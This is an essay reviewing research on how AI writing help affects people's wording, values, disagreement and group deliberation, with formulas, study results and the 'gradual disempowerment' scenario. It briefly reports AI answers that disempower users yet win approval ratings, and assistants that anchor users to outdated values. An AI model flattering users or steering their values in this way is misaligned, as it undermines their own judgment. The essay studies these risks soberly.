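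Sharma and colleagues' test of Anthropic's training is mildly reassuring. They had Claude produce 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used a standard model of human preferences to pick the best answer to each. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. Such answers therefore seem to score better in raw approval ratings than with that preference model. Developers also train models on written principles, which don't have to follow users' ratings.

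### What a hundred similar opinions are worth

A large panel of human reviewers gives less protection if one model has influenced all of them. Suppose 100 people judge whether an AI treats the interests of elderly parents fairly. If their mistakes are independent, they mostly cancel out in the average. The variance of that average, a measure of how far it is likely to be off, is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one person's judgment and n is the number of people.

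If every pair of judgments has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is instead

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller, fully independent panel gives that panel's size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation between reviewers | What 100 reviewers are worth | What 10,000 reviewers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
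| 0.05 | about 17 | about 20 |
| 0.2 | about 5 | about 5 |

A correlation of 0.05 between any two people would be hard to notice, but it removes more than four-fifths of the panel's value. Recruiting more people barely helps, because the effective number of people can't exceed 1/r, which is 20 when the correlation r is 0.05.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much AI raises the correlation between people's value judgments. An increase is plausible, since biased autocomplete moved writers' opinions in a common direction and suggestions drew their essays towards the same topics. But newspapers, schools and religions have long given people shared opinions, so what matters here is how much AI adds to their influence.

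Agreement can also be a good sign, as when 100 people independently conclude that cruelty is wrong. The formula applies to shared errors, and with values it is often unclear what counts as an error. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes the related point that the effects on society depend on how far people let AI's answers replace or strongly anchor their own judgment, not just on how often they see those answers.

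### An assistant that remembers who someone used to be

AI can also hold back changes in a person's values without pushing her towards anyone else's. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models personal assistants that learn what each user values and act accordingly. Because an assistant learns from the user's past, it pulls her back towards values she used to hold.

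Suppose Ruth's circumstances change at a steady speed v, as her father grows frailer. She adjusts to them at a rate w, the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her with strength α, and it updates that picture at a rate λ. Leaving out friends' influence and random change, the equations imply that her values trail her circumstances by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, Ruth trails by 0.1 without an assistant. With an assistant whose pull is 0.2, she trails by 0.5 if it updates slowly, at 0.05, and by 0.15 if it updates at 0.4. So an assistant that has read five years of her work emails, and still writes as though her career comes first, could make her slower to notice that it no longer does.

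Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap" that makes it hard to tell whether people can still disagree with AI about values. In their model, people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both are out of date, so Ruth would have little to disagree with.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the model is based on theory and simulation, not data from real users. The model also assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting one's society is sometimes right.

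### When AI helps people disagree

AI may also help people express disagreements. Someone who objects to a plan for her neighbourhood but writes poorly, or in her second language, may say nothing at a public meeting. The best evidence that AI can help groups deal with disagreements comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public discussion.

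*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that writes group opinion statements, with 5,734 participants. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and returned the winning statements. Members ranked these, criticised the top one in writing, and received revised versions.

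Participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' in 56 percent of cases, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health). Groups disagreed less afterwards, but not when they discussed the questions without a mediator. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population.

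*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI mediator's first statements gave minority views weight in proportion to their share of the group, and that its revised statements gave them more. Human mediators included minority views about as well, so the AI's advantage was mostly in clarity and speed.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can combine views people have already put into words. Participants wrote their opinions before seeing the AI's text and wrote their own objections afterwards. The experiments didn't test whether AI can help a person express a view she couldn't word herself. The 2026 paper proposes an AI coach that would ask people clarifying questions before a discussion, but warns that it could manipulate them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tries to prevent this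 by forbidding its AI to praise or criticise a participant's position.

The Habermas Machine may also depend on people's ability to express their views, which AI phrasing could weaken. Tessler and Evans's team warns that the model predicting people's rankings may be less accurate for those who struggle to do this. If participants had a chatbot write their opinions, the system would be searching for common ground among AI-written texts.

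*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely together. Research on group decisions gives this argument some support, because dissent can lead a group to consider more possibilities and make better decisions. Tessler and Evans's team also worry that seeking approval from very large groups might produce bland statements with little content.

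*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested AI support for dissent more directly, in an experiment with 24 workplace groups in South Korea. Each group had three senior members who agreed and one junior member who didn't. In some groups, an AI posted its own counterarguments, and the junior members felt less marginalised and more satisfied. In others, the AI also paraphrased and posted the junior member's private messages. The seniors discounted these messages because they came from an AI, which left the juniors feeling ignored.

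The juniors also felt less ownership of what they had said when the AI reworded it, according to *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). So the AI helped more by showing that disagreement was acceptable than by speaking for the person who disagreed. It showed this only when the group responded to its counterarguments. When groups ignored them, juniors felt there was even less room for their own concerns.

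Public reluctance may limit such systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to take part in discussions that used AI and expected them to be worse, although most had probably never tried one. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had tried one and liked the results.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take people so much time. But a participant can discover that she disagrees while doing those things. A representative that represented her views perfectly on Monday would still miss the objection she would have thought of on Tuesday while reading someone else's argument.

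### Gradual disempowerment

People could also keep the ability to disagree but lose the power to influence outcomes by disagreeing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI system seizing control.

The paper starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because these systems need them. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and their spending gives firms a reason to provide what they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and people who obey the law willingly.

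If AI does most of this work better or more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it and lose much of their influence. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't. These losses of influence also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and even threaten human survival.

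Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture comes closest to the worry about AI phrasing. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to die out with them. AI can now produce and spread ideas too, and it influences human writing by suggesting phrases. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. People would therefore have to use preferences that an AI-dominated culture had helped to form to judge whether that culture had gone wrong.

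A paper by Sharma and colleagues, which shares two authors with this one, suggests how individual conversations could contribute to the larger process. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but misrepresent their human members' values in their work, they could still win, and important work would drift away from what people want even while people still did some of it.

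*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs a defence, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and reasonably stable governments, and a society whose institutions were failing its people might not keep all of these running. People who saw their incomes and influence shrinking would also have reason to vote, strike and regulate while they still could.

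Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, arguing that the same pressures would weaken people's means of resistance and that economic growth could hide the loss until late. This is possible, but elections, courts, unions and public opinion would have to weaken together, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that this must happen.

Early labour market evidence doesn't show AI displacing workers. Margondai and colleagues cite payroll data on 25,000 Danish workers, in which chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations after two years. These chatbots assisted workers, so the data are only limited evidence about the effects of systems that could replace them.

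AI phrasing is at most a contributing factor in this scenario. Ruth could write every letter herself, know exactly what she wants, and still lose her bargaining power if software can do an engineer's job. Being able to object in her own words would help her mainly before then, while employers and governments still need people like her to agree.

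## Forms of AI help that leave the phrasing to the writer

People who want to put their own thoughts into words can still use AI. They can write before consulting it, have it ask them questions, limit how much they use it, or ask it to comment on a finished draft. They can also use software that shows how much of their text resembles an AI's. These methods preserve different parts of what Ruth did with her notebook.

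| Form of help | Who starts | Who supplies the words | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own draft first, AI afterwards | Writer | Writer, then possibly the AI | Every step, once |
| Questions | AI | Writer | Choosing words and much of retrieval |
| Limited access | Either | Mostly the writer | Retrieval and choosing words, for most of the text |
| Feedback on a finished draft | Writer | Writer, with changes from the AI | Every step once, and noticing a mismatch if she checks each change |
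| Display of AI's share | Either | Either | Reading the text back |

### Writing first or asking AI first

Fourie's advice to write one's own account before getting help has some experimental support, at least for people who aren't in a hurry. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 American adults to imagine they were city councillors. A company had polluted the water and was offering to deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. They earned points for making valid arguments, citing documents and judging how far to trust them.

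Chance decided whether each person had 10 or 30 minutes, and when a chatbot was available.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall of the seven documents, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes the pattern reversed, although no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. People who started alone scored about 1.2 points higher than people who started with the chatbot, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.0, according to a rough calculation from the published averages.

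The most useful comparison is between the 30-minute groups that had the chatbot for the first third and the final third, because both had ten minutes with it and twenty without. The people who had it first did little with their twenty minutes alone, making only 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them than people on the 10-minute schedule, while those who had it last made 1.80 more. This looks like the early stopping Fourie predicted, though the chatbot may also have already supplied the obvious arguments.

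Consulting AI late may have an advantage over never consulting it. People who had the chatbot for the final ten minutes made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them first argued only against the company's offer, then added points in its favour that the chatbot had also made.

Some research seems to favour consulting AI before writing. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) cites a study in which AI did least harm to a text's perceived authenticity when people used it early, to explore ideas. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with Korean undergraduates in which students who got help with ideas became more confident about their writing, while those who got help with sentences became less confident. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*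 (2026) reports that people in its study who used AI only for information or advice felt as strongly as people without AI that their essays were in their own voice. Those who relied on it heavily felt this much less, yet were just as satisfied with the result.

These studies measured how people felt about themselves or their text. If Ruth asks AI for ideas and then writes alone, she may feel the page is entirely hers partly because she has forgotten where the ideas came from, as many of Zindulka and colleagues' participants did.

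### Questions in place of text

*How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) summarises earlier research in which probing questions tended to help writers come up with ideas, while autocomplete tended to hamper them. In the gratitude-writing experiment, more people said that questions made them think deeply than said the same of suggested words.

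In *Actor's Note*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tried this with 29 Korean actors rehearsing roles. Actors often keep a journal in their character's voice, and many struggle to know what to write. For six days, software offered them three questions at a time based on the script, such as "What small habits reveal your personality?" For another six days, they wrote without questions. The order of the two periods was random.

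The actors wrote 371 journal entries. When given questions, they began writing after an average of 142 seconds instead of 228, though they didn't write more or for longer. The share of first-person pronouns rose by 38 percent, and emotion words became more common, especially negative ones (d = 0.51). They also found journaling less demanding and felt more confident about their acting.

The faster start is believable, because the questions gave people something to respond to. The change in language is harder to interpret. The questions addressed the actor as "you" and often asked about feelings, so the answers would naturally contain "I" and emotion words. The "I" also referred to the character, not the actor. Ratings of how well the actors understood their characters didn't differ significantly. Kang and colleagues compared the entries as though each came from a different person, but the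 average actor wrote about 13, so the differences look more certain than they are.

When the AI's questions stopped, some actors felt lost, but others kept asking themselves similar ones. One actor wondered what the AI would have asked about the piece while preparing for a new audition. This is a small sign that people can learn a way of reflecting from questions, as participants in Lira and colleagues' study learned a way of writing cover letters from a good example.

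An AI's questions can also steer what a person writes. One actor wanted to write about something positive but felt that the AI's "depressing questions" pushed the mood the other way. The actors could skip or rewrite any question, and 12 of the 29 rewrote at least one. Ruth would need to be able to do the same if a model kept asking her about salary.

### Limiting access

Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, asked 24 students to write about whether students should choose subjects that interest them or ones likely to lead to jobs. Eight wrote without AI, and eight could use a chatbot as much as they liked. The other eight could send a chatbot at most three requests, and it replied with short, general guidance.

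Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. With groups this small, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 31 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Average grades were between 88 and 90 percent in all three groups.

The students with limited access used 35 percent of their requests for major revisions, while those with unlimited access used 36 percent of theirs for minor ones. Christenson and colleagues suggest that the cap led students to save their requests for what mattered most. But the limited group made only about 20 requests, so 35 percent is about seven.

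The cap on requests may not explain the result, either. Students with unlimited access sent only 4.5 requests each on average, compared with 2.5 in the limited group. The kind of reply differed more than the number of requests did, and the pilot can't separate their effects. If general guidance made the difference, the result would fit the fraction experiments, in which people who asked for hints did better later than people who asked for answers.

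### Checking suggestions on a finished draft

As with any editing, a writer who asks for feedback on a finished draft can lose something if she accepts changes without comparing them with what she wrote. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a way to make people compare the two versions.

In a data science course, 129 students wrote a short research proposal and then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The other four involved an invented or misapplied theory, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of the results and an unsuitable structure. Half the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

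Having to give reasons cut acceptance of the flawed suggestions from 65 to 41 percent. Acceptance of the sound ones didn't fall (81 percent without reasons, 86 percent with them). Since half the suggestions were flawed, the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed fell from

$$\frac{0.65}{0.65 + 0.81} \approx 45\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{0.41}{0.41 + 0.86} \approx 32\%$$

This is a large improvement for such a simple requirement, and the requirement probably caused it, because assignment was random. All the students had seen a notice that AI content can include mistakes, but those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. Warnings about biased autocomplete were similarly ineffective.

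The students' reasons were often thin. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some rejected every flawed one with the same few words. Having to write something may have helped mainly by slowing students down. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who gave reasons typically spent about five minutes on their decisions, compared with two minutes for those who didn't give reasons.

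Ruth could use the same method when a model proposes "I am seeking greater autonomy". To explain why this wording improves on "I want to stop asking permission", she would have to notice that the meaning has changed. But a phrase that slightly misstates her motive may be harder to catch than the flaws in the experiment, which were errors that a knowledgeable reader could identify.

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) found signs that people check an AI's suggestions less carefully when they know how it produces them, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In the study, 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools wrote a cover letter with an assistant that put a deliberate language error into two of every five suggestions. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the rest watched a nine-minute version that also explained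 how it worked.

People who had seen the longer video accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their final letters contained more errors (d = 0.67). They also found the assistant easier to use, so Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding it made them trust it too much. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, edited them or gave the assistant instructions.

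With 24 people per group, this is weak evidence that explanations do harm. Only 42 percent of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67 percent of the others. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting errors, but a study this small could easily miss one. Their eight-person pilot also found the opposite, with faulty suggestions making up 11 percent of those accepted after the longer video and 22 percent after the shorter one. Still, the main study gives no evidence that explaining how an assistant works makes people check its suggestions.

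### Seeing how much came from AI

Writers may not realise how much they have taken from a suggestion. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and a bullet-point outline for the creative one. The researchers measured how closely each text resembled the suggestion, using texts by people who hadn't seen it as a baseline.

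The complete answer influenced participants' writing more than the outline did. When participants had seen the answer, 12.8 percent of the distinct words across their text and the AI's appeared in both, compared with 10.4 percent when they hadn't. Their sentence structure and emotional tone also moved closer to the AI's. With the outline, only tone moved significantly closer. The outline and the complete answer were given for different tasks, so this doesn't prove that outlines are safer.

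Afterwards, 37 of the 47 said they had used the suggestion. Of those, 22 said it had given them direction, and only 10 mentioned wording. As a group, they took more from the AI than most of them described. But Welzel and Vincent didn't compare each person's account with their text, so much of the overlap could have come from a few people who borrowed heavily and said so.

The researchers next built an editor with bars that show writers, as they type, how similar their text is to any AI output they have used. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One found it helpful to see a bar jump after pasting something in. Another tried to bring the bars down. A third concluded from the display, "I could rely more on it". A test with four students can show that people notice the display, but not whether it improves their thinking.

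Such a display could also mislead, because Ruth could lower the similarity score just by rephrasing a model's idea. A saved copy of her notes from before she opened the chatbot would be more useful than the score for remembering what she thought.

### People for whom wording is the obstacle

All of this assumes that writers can find the words if they take the time, but some people can't, or can only with great effort. If they follow advice to do their own phrasing, they may express less of what they think.

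Someone writing in a second language may know exactly what she means in her first language. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) cites a study of business emails in which non-native speakers benefited more than native speakers from suggestions several words long. Kim, Le and colleagues found in *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases* (2024) that 22 non-native speakers relied heavily on AI paraphrases, and that extra information about each paraphrase helped them choose.

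Non-native English speakers may have a clear thought but be unable to tell which English sentence expresses it. Participants in *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* (2023) worried that paraphrases had changed their meaning. One couldn't tell whether a grammatical question to an adviser sounded polite or rude. Another, who wrote roughly eight emails a day, had no trouble choosing a wording. The people who most need suggested wording may therefore be the least able to check it. Translating a suggestion back into the writer's first language would at least let her check it against a sentence she fully understands.

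People with dyslexia often have difficulty with spelling and reading, which a tool can take over without changing the thought. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026) describes Goodman and colleagues' test of LaMPost, an AI writing aid for adults with dyslexia. Participants were enthusiastic about its rewriting features, but the model wasn't accurate enough to be reliable. Mistakes matter more for these writers because checking a rewritten email means more reading. Software that reads the new version aloud could help.

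Aphasia, a language disorder that affects about a third of stroke survivors, shows most clearly that a person can have a thought without the word for it. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with 11 people with aphasia. One woman wanted to mention her nephew's kindergarten graduation but could only say "grad" until somebody finished the word for her. Another says the wrong day when arranging to meet, even though she knows it is wrong. Her husband helps by asking questions such as "Do you mean chicken?" The researchers designed four AI prototypes around needs like these. The tools showed promise but sometimes failed to capture what the person meant.

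People who depend on a system to supply their words may still care whether those words are their own. *I, Robot?* (2025), a first-person account of an AI-powered communication aid, cites earlier research in which some users felt uncomfortable when they could no longer separate their own voice from the system's.

### Recognising a thought or replacing it

The woman who said "grad" recognised "graduation" because she already knew what she meant, and she would have rejected "gradient". A supplied word helps someone recognise a thought only if she would turn down a wrong one. Suppose a model's suggestions are right half the time, and a person accepts right words with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The chance that a word she has accepted is right is then

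$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose half the words a model suggests are right. If a writer accepts 90 percent of the right words and 10 percent of the wrong ones, a word she accepts has a 90 percent chance of being right. If she instead accepts 80 percent of the wrong ones, the chance falls to about 53 percent, hardly better than the model's 50 percent. She could feel equally satisfied in both cases.

This matters most for people who struggle to name their emotions. Luminet and Nielson (2024), in *Alexithymia*, describe a trait that includes difficulty identifying feelings and describing them. Someone who can identify a feeling but not describe it is in much the same position as the woman who said "grad". *More than labels* suggests that alexithymia may partly reflect trouble retrieving emotion words, and a list of words could help. Someone who can't identify the feeling has little to compare the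 words with, so she may accept any that sound plausible.

Leaving her to write alone is also imperfect. *Language or rating scales based classifications of emotions* warns that written descriptions may be a less accurate guide to the emotions of people with high alexithymia. A reasonable compromise is for her to first record whatever she can, such as what happened, what she did or where she felt the emotion in her body. The model could then offer several different words, with "none of these" as an option, and ask what in her notes fits the one she picks.

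An experiment could show whether a model's suggested word helps people recognise a feeling or replaces it with the model's guess. Researchers could ask people to describe an upsetting event, randomly choose whether the model suggests "guilt" or "grief", and ask a week later what they had felt. The suggestion would be helping if people mostly rejected the word that didn't fit and their later descriptions were the same whichever word they had seen. It would be replacing the feeling if their descriptions followed the word they were given.
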